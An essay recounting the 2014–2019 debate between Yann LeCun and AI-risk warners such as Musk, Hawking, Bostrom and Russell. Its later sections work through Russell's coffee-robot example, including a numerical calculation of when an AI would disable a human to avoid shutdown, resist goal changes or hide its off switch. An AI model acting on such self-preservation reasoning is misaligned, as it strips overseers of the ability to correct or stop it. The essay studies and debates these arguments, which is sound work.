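# Yann LeCun's replies to Musk's and Hawking's warnings about AI, 2014–2019

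## What Musk, Hawking and Bostrom warned of in 2014 and 2015

Yann LeCun is a computer scientist best known for the convolutional neural network, a kind of program that learns to recognise images by passing many small pattern detectors across every part of a picture. He became director of AI research at Facebook in late 2013 while keeping a part-time post at New York University, according to the Simons Foundation's short biography *Yann LeCun*. The laboratory he founded at Facebook was called Facebook AI Research, or FAIR.

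Within months of LeCun joining Facebook, several famous people began to warn that AI might one day end human control of the world, or even human life. The best known were the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, joined them in January 2015. They worried most about superintelligence, a machine far better than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. They thought it would bring an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. LeCun disagreed, mainly because he thought even human-level AI was a long way off and because he saw intelligence and autonomy as different things.

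### The warnings in order

Hawking's warning came first, on 1 May 2014, when Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) published an article in the London newspaper *The Independent*. *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about superhuman AI, had prompted them to write it. Hawking's co-authors were Stuart Russell, who had co-written a standard AI textbook, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They argued that no law of physics stops matter from computing better than a human brain does, and that a machine with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design, an idea they traced to Irving Good in 1965. They warned that such a machine might then outwit financial markets and political leaders, and develop weapons that people could not understand. In the short term, they wrote, the effect of AI depends on who controls it, and in the long term on whether it can be controlled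 at all. They gave no date beyond "the coming decades", and complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was studying the problem.

Musk spoke more loosely. Asked on CNBC in 2014 about the dangers of AI, he answered that "there have been movies about this, you know, like Terminator". Fortune (2017) later connected this remark with his investment in the British AI company DeepMind. At the start of August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's new book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduced that message and a second one, in which Musk hoped that humans were not merely "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system.

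Musk gave his most famous warning on 24 October 2014, while taking questions at a conference for the centenary of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported that he said AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and that he was increasingly inclined to want regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international. He then added, "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon." *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (Kedmey, 2014) quoted the rest of the image, in which a man with a pentagram and holy water feels sure that he can control the demon, which Musk said "didn't work out".

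In *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, a *New York Times* article, Metz (2018) described a dinner on 19 November 2014 at the Palo Alto home of Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. Zuckerberg, two leading researchers from Facebook's AI laboratory and two other executives tried to persuade Musk that he was wrong. According to LeCun, who was there, Musk told the table, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg would discuss the evening in detail, so the quotation comes from a witness on Facebook's side of the argument. Metz added that a few weeks later Musk telephoned LeCun to ask for the names of top AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

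Hawking returned to the subject on 2 December in a BBC interview, reported in *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. Asked about the new software that helped him to speak, which used a basic form of AI, he called such primitive AI very useful but said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, while humans, limited by slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete, and would be superseded".

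Gates was the mildest of the four. During a public question session on Reddit on 28 January 2015, a user asked him how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* quotes his answer in full. Gates wrote that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well, but that a few decades later they would be intelligent enough "to be a concern". He said he agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were unconcerned.

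### Bostrom's two theses

The reasoning behind these short statements came largely from Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* appeared in 2014. Its central argument rests on two claims that he had already made in a journal article, and the later dispute was about these claims.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the first claim the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can, in principle, go with almost any final goal, so the two can vary independently, like positions on the two axes of a graph. A car's route planner, for example, will find the fastest road to a hospital or to a house the driver means to burgle, and a more capable planner would help the burglar more. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gave a human example: someone as intelligent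 as Einstein could, without contradiction, have counting blades of grass as their only aim in life.

Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. This was his answer to the natural objection that a truly intelligent machine would see that killing people is wrong. Even if moral truths exist and would motivate any fully rational being, a machine could plan superbly without being able to grasp them. He allowed some exceptions to the thesis, since a very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns what is logically possible, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a machine whatever goal they liked. Bostrom thought that a goal such as calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to build in than a concern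 for human welfare.

The second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different final goals will have many of the same sub-goals, because some things help with almost any plan. Bostrom's everyday example was filing a tax return. Hardly anyone has a drive to file one, but people with all sorts of ambitions do it because failing to do so causes trouble that would interfere with whatever they want.

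The argument about survival is that a machine whose goal reaches into the future has a reason to stay switched on, because it can work towards the goal only while it is running. This holds even if its designers gave it no wish to survive. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, since it would then no longer work towards the present one. Bostrom added that it would have reason to seek greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Even a modest goal would not obviously set a limit. A machine told to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep gathering resources to check repeatedly that there were 32. Each check would be worth less than the last, but the machine would have no reason to stop if it valued nothing else more and lost nothing by checking.

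Together, the two theses imply that a machine could be dangerous without any ill will. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would cooperate with people for as long as cooperation produced the most digits. Bostrom wrote that its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" if it came to predict that a world without humans would yield more digits.

Bostrom did not claim that every AI system would behave this way. An agent that could not easily gain resources, or that had equally strong rivals, might not find expansion worthwhile. The frightening cases therefore require a machine far more powerful than its rivals, and in his book he tried to show how one might arise. According to Brundage, Bostrom treated the growth of a system's intelligence as depending on the effort that goes into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. Once the system itself supplies most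 of that effort, growth could become very fast, and a single project might pull ahead of everyone else.

This part drew the most doubt at the time, and Brundage collected several objections to it. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for many separate mental skills, so there is no one place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to outrun the rest of the world. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), suspected that machines might hit the same wall of complexity that may limit human minds. Brundage thought the book had shown that a rapid takeover was worth studying but had not come close to settling whether it would happen. That seems fair, since someone can accept both theses about goals and still doubt that anybody will build a machine with an open-ended goal and the power to pursue it unchecked.

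### Malice and competence

Two weeks before the demon remark, Musk described a machine that would kill people without being hostile to them. *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (Geier, 2014) reported his example of a program for removing junk e-mail that keeps improving itself and finally finds that the surest method is to remove the humans who cause the junk. Musk was worried about a self-improving machine whose "utility function" was harmful to humanity. A utility function, which AI researchers also call an objective, is a numerical score for outcomes that a system tries to make as high as possible. The example is very close to Bostrom's warnings. But Musk's best-known images were the demon and Skynet, the computer system that tries to wipe out humankind in the *Terminator* films, and anyone who met the warnings through them could reasonably conclude that he expected machines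 to turn hostile. Even Geier's report on the spam filter opened with the murderous machines of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and *The Matrix*.

Hawking drew the distinction most clearly, though only in October 2015, when his written answers to questions on Reddit appeared. One question came from a teacher of AI whose classes always ended in "The Terminator Conversation", as the teacher called it. The teacher told students that the software has no motives or evil morality and merely optimises a function that people wrote. Hawking agreed, and blamed the media for misrepresenting what people had said. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote in the answers, which Tegmark (2015) republished in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. A superintelligent machine would be extremely good at reaching its goals, and if those goals did not match ours, "we're in trouble". Hawking compared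 humanity to ants at the site of a hydroelectric project, whose manager has nothing against ants but will flood an anthill that stands where the water will rise.

In other answers in the same set, Hawking moved away from the language of his BBC interview, where he had said humans "couldn't compete". That phrase had suggested rival species struggling for survival, and a biologist objected that machines have no evolutionary history and so no reason to want to reproduce or take over. Hawking conceded that people should not expect a designed machine to have the goals of an evolved creature. He then argued from instrumental convergence, an idea he credited to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, that a very intelligent AI would probably come to seek survival and resources as a step towards its other goals. He was more cautious about timing than his reputation suggested, writing that researchers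 did not agree on when human-level AI would come and that nobody should trust a person who claimed to know.

### Celebrities against researchers

In January 2015 about 70 researchers met in Puerto Rico to discuss AI safety, with no reporters present. The organiser, the Future of Life Institute, then issued an open letter asking for research into making AI "robust and beneficial". Some news outlets described the letter as a call to save humanity from machines. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) attacked CNET and BBC News for this, and for padding their stories with old quotations from Musk and Hawking. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter, told the magazine that one purpose of the letter was to calm the hysteria. Within days the magazine had to add that it had underplayed the institute's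 interest in superintelligence, because Musk had just promised $10 million for research the institute would oversee.

Press complaints about hype soon turned into a dispute over who was entitled to an opinion. After Gates's answer on Reddit, Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) set him, Musk and Hawking against "genuine A.I. researchers", with LeCun and Bengio prominent among them. In March, Sherman (2015) described much the same two sides in *Fortune*, in *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*. Bengio had a more personal reason to dislike the coverage. He told Popular Science, for *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, that an unbalanced reader might believe the claims of extreme danger and target people like him.

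The two sides of the debate overlapped from the start. Russell had signed Hawking's first article, and *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: Rise of the Machines"* (2015) pointed out that LeCun and Bengio had both signed the open letter, alongside Hawking, Musk and Bostrom. Bostrom did not treat celebrity support as evidence. He told The Register (2015) that people like Musk and Hawking were valuable mainly because they drew attention and money to the subject, and he complained in a short essay, *A Difficult Topic* (2015), that people could not discuss the future of machines without bringing up science fiction.

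In May 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander responded to the press with a list of AI researchers. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (Alexander, 2015) named ten living researchers of high standing, including Russell, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). It also named two dead researchers, Good and Alan Turing. The list disproved the claim that no real expert was worried. It was a weak measure of opinion in the field, because Alexander had looked for people who fit his criteria, and because those criteria included anyone who expected a "near-term singularity" (runaway growth of machine intelligence), whether or not they feared it. Hans Moravec, for example, qualified even though he welcomed intelligent robots as humanity's heirs.

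Alexander did not want to argue by competing lists. He argued that sceptics and worriers both thought human-level AI was far away, opposed a ban on research, and wanted a few bright people to start early on the problem. He called LeCun "probably the most vocal skeptic of AI risk" and then quoted him in favour of designing precautions in advance. Alexander did find serious disagreement over whether researchers could deal with the danger when they came to it, or whether a sudden jump in machine intelligence would leave them no time.

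## LeCun's case, from the first interviews to "Don't Fear the Terminator"

LeCun made his case in interviews, question sessions and Facebook posts, starting before Hawking's article appeared. Between 2014 and 2018 he gave five reasons to doubt that machines would take over: dangerous machines were far off, they would lack the drives that make people seek power, only very bad engineering could produce one that ran out of control, a specialised machine could destroy any that did, and laws would restrain machines as they restrain companies. When he wrote a full article on the subject in 2019, he relied almost entirely on the point about drives.

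### Fog, brick walls and S-curves

In February 2014 the data-science site KDnuggets asked LeCun whether AI would reach the singularity that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had predicted. He answered that machines would eventually rival humans in intelligence but that he did not really believe in the singularity (Piatetsky, 2014, *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*). He compared pursuing a new technique to driving on what feels like an open highway but is really a parking lot in thick fog, with a brick wall at the far end. Researchers had made this mistake with one method after another since the perceptron, an early, simple neural network, and each time a backlash followed the hype. LeCun thought it might happen again with deep learning, his own field.

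He also said that people in the middle of rapid progress feel they are on an exponential curve, but the early part of a sigmoid, or S-curve, looks much the same. In the textbook version, a quantity *x* grows exponentially when its rate of growth is *rx*, where *r* is a constant. It follows an S-curve when the rate is *rx*(1 − *x*/*K*), where *K* is a ceiling. While *x* is only 1% of *K*, the two rates differ by 1%, a difference that would be almost impossible to measure. When *x* reaches half of *K*, growth is half the exponential rate.

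LeCun added that the singularity needs growth steeper than an exponential, which approaches infinity at a particular date, as when a quantity grows at a rate proportional to its own square. The shape of the curve depends on damping, or friction, and he complained that futurists seemed to assume there would be none. He told *IEEE Spectrum*, in an interview excerpted in Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical*, that the limits might be physical, economic or societal.

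LeCun's S-curve argument is a good reason to doubt a sudden explosion of intelligence. He was in effect betting that machines would become harder to improve as they got better. But the argument doesn't show where the curve will flatten. It could level off far above human ability, and LeCun himself expected machines to reach at least human level.

He applied the argument to existential risk during a Reddit question session, which FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA* dates to 15 May. A user asked about the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had long argued that researchers must learn to make AI "friendly" before they make it powerful. LeCun replied that machines intelligent enough to threaten humanity were still "very, very far" off, which left time to think about the problem. He also expected AI to arrive gradually, so nobody would wake up one day to find it there. He named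 two big obstacles for the next several years: combining deep learning with reasoning, and getting machines to learn without labelled examples.

His estimate hardly changed over the next three years. *The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015) describes a symposium in December 2015 where he and Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, both raised the prospect of another "AI winter", a long stall in research. In April 2017 LeCun still thought that human-level machines were decades away, according to *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* (Castellanos, 2017).

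His forecasts could also be too cautious. On 27 January 2016 DeepMind unveiled AlphaGo, a program that had beaten the European champion at the board game Go. Two weeks earlier, Metz reported, LeCun had called the existence of such a machine unlikely. One miss about a board game does not refute a forecast about general intelligence, but when the path is uncertain, progress may prove easier than expected as well as harder. LeCun came close to admitting this in 2015, when a reporter asked what stood between researchers and human-like AI. "We have no idea," he answered, adding that this was why the date was so hard to predict. His answer supports wide uncertainty, but only weakly supports the claim that there are decades to spare.

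People who accepted LeCun's timeline could still disagree about what to do in the meantime. At the December 2015 symposium, Shane Legg of DeepMind called AI safety "both overblown and underemphasized" and argued for working out the technical and legal questions in advance, because good answers would be hard to produce once people needed them.

### Machines without instincts

LeCun's best argument was about machines' motives, and it would apply even if superintelligence were close. In January 2015 he told Popular Science that people were confusing intelligence with autonomy. He gave a fuller version later that year in Business Insider's e-mail interview *Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*. He thought some advanced machines would probably have emotions, which he explained as the effect of basic drives and of anticipating rewards, but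 he saw no reason for those emotions to match human ones. Machines would have no jealousy, greed or instinct for self-preservation unless people built these in, and he could not see why anyone would. Designers could build in altruism instead. Most systems would be specialised and have no emotions, like a car's autopilot.

In 2016 he explained why so many people expected otherwise. City AM's *Phew! Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat* reported his answers in a question session on Quora. He argued that because humans are the only highly intelligent beings people have dealt with, they assume that traits that accompany intelligence in humans must accompany it everywhere. He called this "a complete fallacy". "The will to dominate is a very human one," he wrote, adding that only certain humans have it.

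The argument is strong because it rightly puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks a clever machine will want to rule. They have to explain where that wish would come from. Humans are only one species, which is a very small sample, and evolution explains the wish in them, but machines have a different history. Bostrom had an answer in instrumental convergence, which LeCun's statements about jealousy and greed did not address.

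### A car without brakes

In February 2016 LeCun wrote on Facebook that a takeover in the style of *The Terminator* would require "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes" and no regard for safety. He compared it to building a car with no seat belts, no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody could turn off. Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced the post in full in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*.

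The important word is "conjunction". If a disaster needs four separate blunders, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of happening, the chance of all four is one in 10,000. Ordinary engineering gets much of its safety from adding layers that are unlikely to fail together. This calculation is wrong if the failures share a cause. A company racing a competitor might skip the brakes, the belts and the off switch for the same reason, which would make a disaster almost as likely as the race itself.

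A reply came within days from Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He agreed that any danger was probably decades away and pointed out that he and Bostrom had always said so. But he objected that LeCun was describing a malevolent machine, and said he knew of no one who was worried about that. He quoted Russell's observation that a system told to optimise some variables will often push the ones left out of its objective to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about those. On that view, a single mistake in the objective could have the same effect as several mistakes.

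On Quora LeCun put the disagreement more sharply. He thought people would have to be very stupid to let AI become an existential threat, while others claimed people would have to be very smart to prevent it. If competent engineers normally build safe machines, LeCun's comparison with a car is the right one. But ordinary competence may not be enough if a very capable machine is dangerous until somebody solves a hard problem. LeCun took the first view because he thought people clever enough to build superhuman machines would probably not be stupid enough to give them "infinite power to destroy humanity".

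In the same Facebook post, LeCun argued that if someone built an evil general intelligence, people could build a specialised one whose only purpose was to destroy it. Machines already beat humans at narrow tasks, he noted, giving the example of a $30 toy that wins at chess. With equal computing power, the specialised machine would win because the general one would have to use some of its resources to take over the world. LeCun ended the argument with "Checkmate", but he had enclosed the entire post in mock computer tags that marked it as "not being really serious". Muehlhauser assumed that the label applied only to the argument about the specialised machine and did not respond to it. On Quora, LeCun made the same claim without the label and compared the specialised machine to a tiger, a shark or a virus, any of which can kill a more intelligent human.

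It is unclear how much LeCun meant to rely on this argument. It depends mostly on the assumption of equal computing power, which fails in the cases that worried Bostrom most. Chess is also a poor model for the fight, because its rules are fixed and the chess toy's opponent cannot unplug it. Still, the basic idea is sensible, since Bostrom also thought that strong rivals could hold a machine back.

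### Laws, companies and aeroplanes

In the 2014 Reddit session, LeCun had compared AI with nuclear technology and biotechnology, for which societies had to work out guidelines and safety measures. He developed this comparison in a backstage interview at a conference, Axios' *Facebook's Yann LeCun*. In a talk before the interview, he had again said that machines would not have human failings such as greed. The interviewer asked him about a hypothetical case in which greed played no part. A hedge fund programs a bot to maximise its returns, and the bot finds that the best way is to buy a lot of food and then destroy the rest of the world's supply.

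LeCun answered that society has many checks and balances to stop evil from gaining infinite power, though he did not say that such a bot was impossible. He said that most companies work for neither good nor evil and simply maximise profit, and that laws keep them from wrecking the economy. He expected the same for AI. Making AI safe would take time, he said, as learning to build aeroplanes that do not crash had. He also mentioned the Partnership on AI, a forum he had helped to found where companies such as Google and Facebook could discuss safe and unbiased AI with groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union.

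This statement comes closer than LeCun's other early ones to addressing Bostrom's argument directly. LeCun accepts that a machine might do terrible harm while faithfully pursuing the goal its owners gave it, and he looks for restraints outside the machine. His comparison with companies is fair for systems that people can inspect, fine or shut down. It is less reassuring about a superintelligence, because laws restrain companies only while courts and police are stronger than the companies. The comparison with aeroplanes has a similar limit. Engineers learned a great deal from crashes because the rest of the world remained free to improve the next design, which might not be true after a disaster caused by a superintelligence.

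### What he did not reject

LeCun was less dismissive than the press made him look. In his Reddit answer about Yudkowsky, he said that dangerous machines were very far off, then immediately called the risk "a problem we have to take very seriously". In January 2015 he partly defended Musk, telling Popular Science that the comparison with nuclear weapons was "exaggerated, but also misinterpreted". On Quora he wrote that he was not saying an existential threat was impossible.

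LeCun signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which Galef (2015) announced on 11 January 2015 in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. Signing it committed him to fairly little. The letter calls for AI systems to "do what we want them to do" and mentions avoiding "potential pitfalls", but does not mention extinction or superintelligence.

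The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) go further. Principle 21 calls for planning and mitigation to match the expected impact of AI's risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", and principle 22 demands strict control of systems that improve or copy themselves. According to Metz, LeCun attended the private meeting in California in January 2017 where the principles took shape, but this does not establish that he signed them. A sceptic could have signed comfortably, since principle 21 requires little effort from someone who thinks the expected impact is tiny.

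By then he had also appeared alongside people who were worried about AI. The programme of a 2016 conference on the ethics of AI at NYU lists his talk, "Should We Fear Future AI Systems?", on 14 October, in the same morning session as Bostrom's. Russell and Yudkowsky spoke the next day, as did the philosopher Steve Petersen, whose abstract noted that the machine Bostrom feared would act "not through any malice". So a conference where LeCun spoke included the argument that AI could be dangerous without being hostile, three years before he published his own article.

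### The argument of 2019

On 26 September 2019 *Scientific American* published *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019) on its blog network. LeCun, now Facebook's chief AI scientist, had written it with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They began with HAL, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and with Skynet, and complained that science fiction had made it almost a law of nature that an intelligent machine will do whatever it must to survive. Their reply amounts to this:

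1. Intelligence is the ability to gain and use knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It supplies the means and never the goal.
2. Animals want to survive, and some of them want to dominate, because natural selection built those wants into their nervous systems.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
4. So an AI system will not seek survival or power unless people give it that goal.

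LeCun and Zador compared intelligence to horns, claws and flight, which can all help an animal survive. They argued that intelligence does not make an animal want to rule any more than horns do. In their view, people connect intelligence with the desire to rule because humans descend from violent primates among whom clever individuals rose in rank and had more offspring.

To argue that intelligence need not bring a drive to dominate, LeCun and Zador turned to other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy or ruling matriarch. The males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans mostly live alone. The females do not seek dominance, and the males occasionally fight over access to them. LeCun and Zador concluded that the urge to dominate is linked more to testosterone than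 to intelligence, and remarked that the humans who seek power are rarely the smartest. In a later interview with The Hub, LeCun said that evolution had made humans like baboons and chimpanzees in this respect, and unlike orangutans.

LeCun and Zador took other dangers seriously in the *Scientific American* article. They wrote that people would almost certainly turn AI into weapons and that it might bring new kinds of warfare. They cited a forecast that AI could eventually displace 47% of jobs in the United States, and they expected inequality to grow unless governments changed their tax and spending policies. They also worried about failures in systems that lives depend on. In their worst case, armies of superintelligent robots fight a third world war, but the robots remain "under our command", and humans have only themselves to blame.

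That ending is bolder than it looks, because LeCun had spent five years saying that superintelligence was far away. Here he and Zador imagined superintelligent armed robots and still expected people to be in charge. The ending also narrows the dispute. LeCun and Zador denied that machines would take over by accident, but a war between armies of such robots might well kill everyone, which would be an existential catastrophe by the usual definition.

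### How far the argument reaches

The elephants are better evidence than they may first seem. Males and females have broadly similar minds, yet only one sex fights for rank, so intelligence can hardly explain the difference. The animal cases therefore refute the idea that a clever creature must want to dominate, a lesson some may have drawn from *The Terminator*.

But they are evidence about rank among animals of the same kind. Hawking's engineer floods the anthill without seeking rank among ants, and a machine could likewise push people aside without seeking rank among them. LeCun and Zador offered no evidence for their remark about powerful humans, so it adds little.

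Their first premise should have been common ground, since it is very close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. LeCun and Zador found it reassuring because it means that intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it", while Bostrom was alarmed that no amount of intelligence would correct a badly chosen goal. Which reaction makes sense depends on whether people can reliably give a machine the goal they have in mind. LeCun and Zador largely assumed that they can. They quoted the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, that a robot may not harm a human or let one come to harm, but did not discuss how an engineer would turn that into an objective.

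Even if animals got their drive for power from natural selection, it does not follow that a system without that history will never seek power. LeCun and Zador's conclusion also requires that natural selection and deliberate instruction be the only two ways a system could come to seek it. Their own definition of intelligence makes this doubtful, because an ability to find means to a goal, unlike horns, can be used to discover new tactics, and power is useful for a great many goals. In the article, they never discuss power sought as a means to something else. Russell raised this objection within days, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch the coffee (The Next Web, 2019).

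## Russell's objection and the Facebook debate of 2019

Russell's objection was already several years old by 2019. In his 2016 reply to LeCun, Muehlhauser had quoted Russell's warning that a system will often give extreme values to variables that its objective leaves out.

Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that takes the request "as fast as possible" literally and drives to the airport at 180 miles an hour. If the passenger adds the speed limit to the request, the car accelerates and brakes as hard as it can and swerves through traffic to stay at the legal maximum. Russell thinks people will eventually add enough conditions for a car, because driving has only local effects and engineers can test cars in simulators and with professional drivers at the wheel. He doubts they could do the same for a superintelligent machine, which would have global reach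 and give them no second try.

### The robot that fetches coffee

Russell disputed LeCun's view of self-preservation in an interview for Maureen Dowd's *Elon Musk’s Billion-Dollar Crusade to Stop the A.I. Apocalypse* (2017), a *Vanity Fair* article. LeCun kept saying that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation, which Russell called "simply and mathematically false". Russell argued that a robot sent to fetch coffee cannot do so if it is dead, so it has a reason to stay alive until the coffee arrives. He added that people had explained this to LeCun "in very simple terms".

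LeCun posted the *Scientific American* article on his Facebook page in September 2019, and a commenter named Elliot Olds complained that he had never seen LeCun address this point. Russell joined in with a stricter version of it. He described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that chooses actions step by step to gain the most expected reward. The agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some chance, "however small", of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell wrote that the best plan must include pressing the button, though nobody has given the agent any hatred, desire for power or survival instinct. A member of the forum LessWrong copied out the exchange as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

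For example, suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1 and the human has a 0.01 probability of switching the robot off on the way. Disabling the human first removes that risk but takes one extra step, and each step of delay multiplies the value of the coffee by 0.999.

- Going straight for the coffee is worth 0.99 × 1 = 0.99.
- Disabling the human first is worth 0.999 × 1 = 0.999.

So the robot disables the human. Russell's "however small" needs a qualification here, because the robot gains from disabling the human only if the human's chance of using the switch is above 0.001. His claim holds exactly when pressing the button carries no penalty for the robot.

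LeCun proposed adding a safeguard term, a part of the objective that penalises harmful ways of reaching the goal. If the robot loses *c* for disabling the human, that plan is worth 0.999 − *c*, so any penalty above 0.009 makes going straight for the coffee the better choice. Zador pointed out that humans might retaliate, which can have the same effect without any change to the objective. If attacking the human creates a probability *q* that the coffee never arrives, disabling first is worth 0.999 × (1 − *q*), and leaving the human alone is better once *q* exceeds about 0.9%.

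A small penalty can fail, though. Suppose the designers choose 0.02, about twice what they need. If the robot does something alarming and the human becomes 50% likely to reach for the switch, going straight is worth only 0.5, while disabling the human is worth 0.979 even after the penalty. The robot would then disable the human just when people most want the switch to work. The designers can prevent this by setting the penalty above 0.999, the most the robot could gain by disabling the human. But that penalty would not stop the robot from locking the kitchen door behind it or hiding the switch.

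Russell is therefore right about the objective without any penalties, and LeCun is right that adding a simple penalty fixes it. They disagree about whether designers will foresee every penalty they need.

### LeCun's five replies

Bengio asked LeCun for his response to Russell, and LeCun gave five:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to preserve itself, and people can turn it off.
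2. Designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguard terms.
3. They would have to be rather incompetent not to keep a way of adding new terms when the machine misbehaves in a way nobody foresaw. Education and laws do this for humans.
4. Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and its size and needs leave it vulnerable to physical attack.
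5. A specialised machine could neutralise a rogue one, as he had argued in 2016.

LeCun said he understood instrumental convergence perfectly well, but thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people smart enough to build superintelligent machines were foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He also complained that Russell had called him stupid in *Vanity Fair*, although the passage he pasted into the thread does not contain the word.

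The first reply works for a robot fetching a single cup of coffee, but a robot that has to keep an office supplied never finishes its job. The third reply matters most because it does not require designers to foresee everything, but it does require the machine to accept correction. If people plan to make the coffee robot fetch tea instead, a future in which it fetches tea scores zero on its present objective, so it has the same reason to block the change as to stop them from switching it off. Bostrom had made this argument in 2012, and LeCun did not address it in his five replies.

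Zador questioned whether switching off the human was the optimal solution. He argued that a robot that was not omnipotent would run a considerable risk by killing people, who might also build well-armed "protector robots" to stop it. An omnipotent robot would have endless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that Zador had changed the problem, which he compared to denying that 2 + 2 is 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. Zador answered that if someone asks for two numbers that add up to 4, then 642 and −638 are a correct answer but hardly a natural one.

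Zador makes a good case that exterminating humans would rarely be the best way to get coffee. But he concedes the milder claim about robots escaping human control, since a robot behind a force field has done so without hurting anyone. Russell said he wanted to avoid that too.

LeCun then argued that instrumental sub-goals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives, because otherwise orangutans would try to dominate one another. This may be true of animals, which plan only a little way ahead. In an MDP, however, the value of a sub-goal is exactly the amount by which it raises the expected reward. The off switch in the example matters only because it affects whether the robot gets the coffee, and that is enough to change the robot's plan.

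Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, asked why anyone would build a coffee machine that could kill people without also giving it priorities. She said the machine needed value alignment, meaning an objective that matches what people want, and she was optimistic that researchers could achieve it. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute answered that there are too many caveats to write them all into an objective, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough. Russell said that researchers were building misaligned machines "all the time", because the standard method in AI assumes an objective that is fixed and known.

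*Fetch The Coffee!* (2019), a LessWrong post written the next month, offered a stronger argument for LeCun's side than the ones he had used. It distinguishes a simple coffee-carrying robot, for which "kill the human" is just button A, an action with no further meaning, from a general servant that understands English. The general servant must infer that "fetch the coffee" means to bring the drink now, in a cup, and by a sensible route. The post argues that it would be odd if the same understanding failed only on killing people, so building the intelligence may also provide some of the safeguards.

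Commenters on the post replied that the servant would still have some underlying objective, such as satisfying requests, which its designers could get wrong. The servant might, for example, breed creatures whose requests are very easy to satisfy. The post weakens the idea that a brilliant machine would misunderstand a simple sentence, but it has less force against a machine that understands what people meant and has an objective that gives their meaning no weight.

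### Clicks, corporations and the climate

One of Russell's examples of a bad objective came from LeCun's own industry, where social media systems choose posts to maximise clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. He said it had also limited clickbait and favoured posts that friends shared. Russell thought this proved his point. He wrote that Facebook's platform was not very intelligent but was "super-powerful", because it reached billions of people for hours every day, and that the company had still put the wrong objective into it. LeCun called the story unremarkable, saying that bad side effects had emerged and the company had acted to correct them.

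The Facebook case supports both Russell and LeCun. It shows that competent engineers at a rich company can give a powerful system a harmful objective without being "unbelievably stupid", and that they can replace the objective later. But the software did not resist the replacement, and *Human Compatible* says that such algorithms do not even know that humans exist. Facebook's success is therefore little evidence of whether people could correct a machine that understood what they were about to do.

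LeCun saw nothing new in the general problem, and again compared it to using laws to restrain people and companies. He now added that machines should be easier to control, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, while parents and lawmakers can only teach, reward and punish. He accepted that there would be mistakes, as when early jetliners lost their wings, but claimed that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such".

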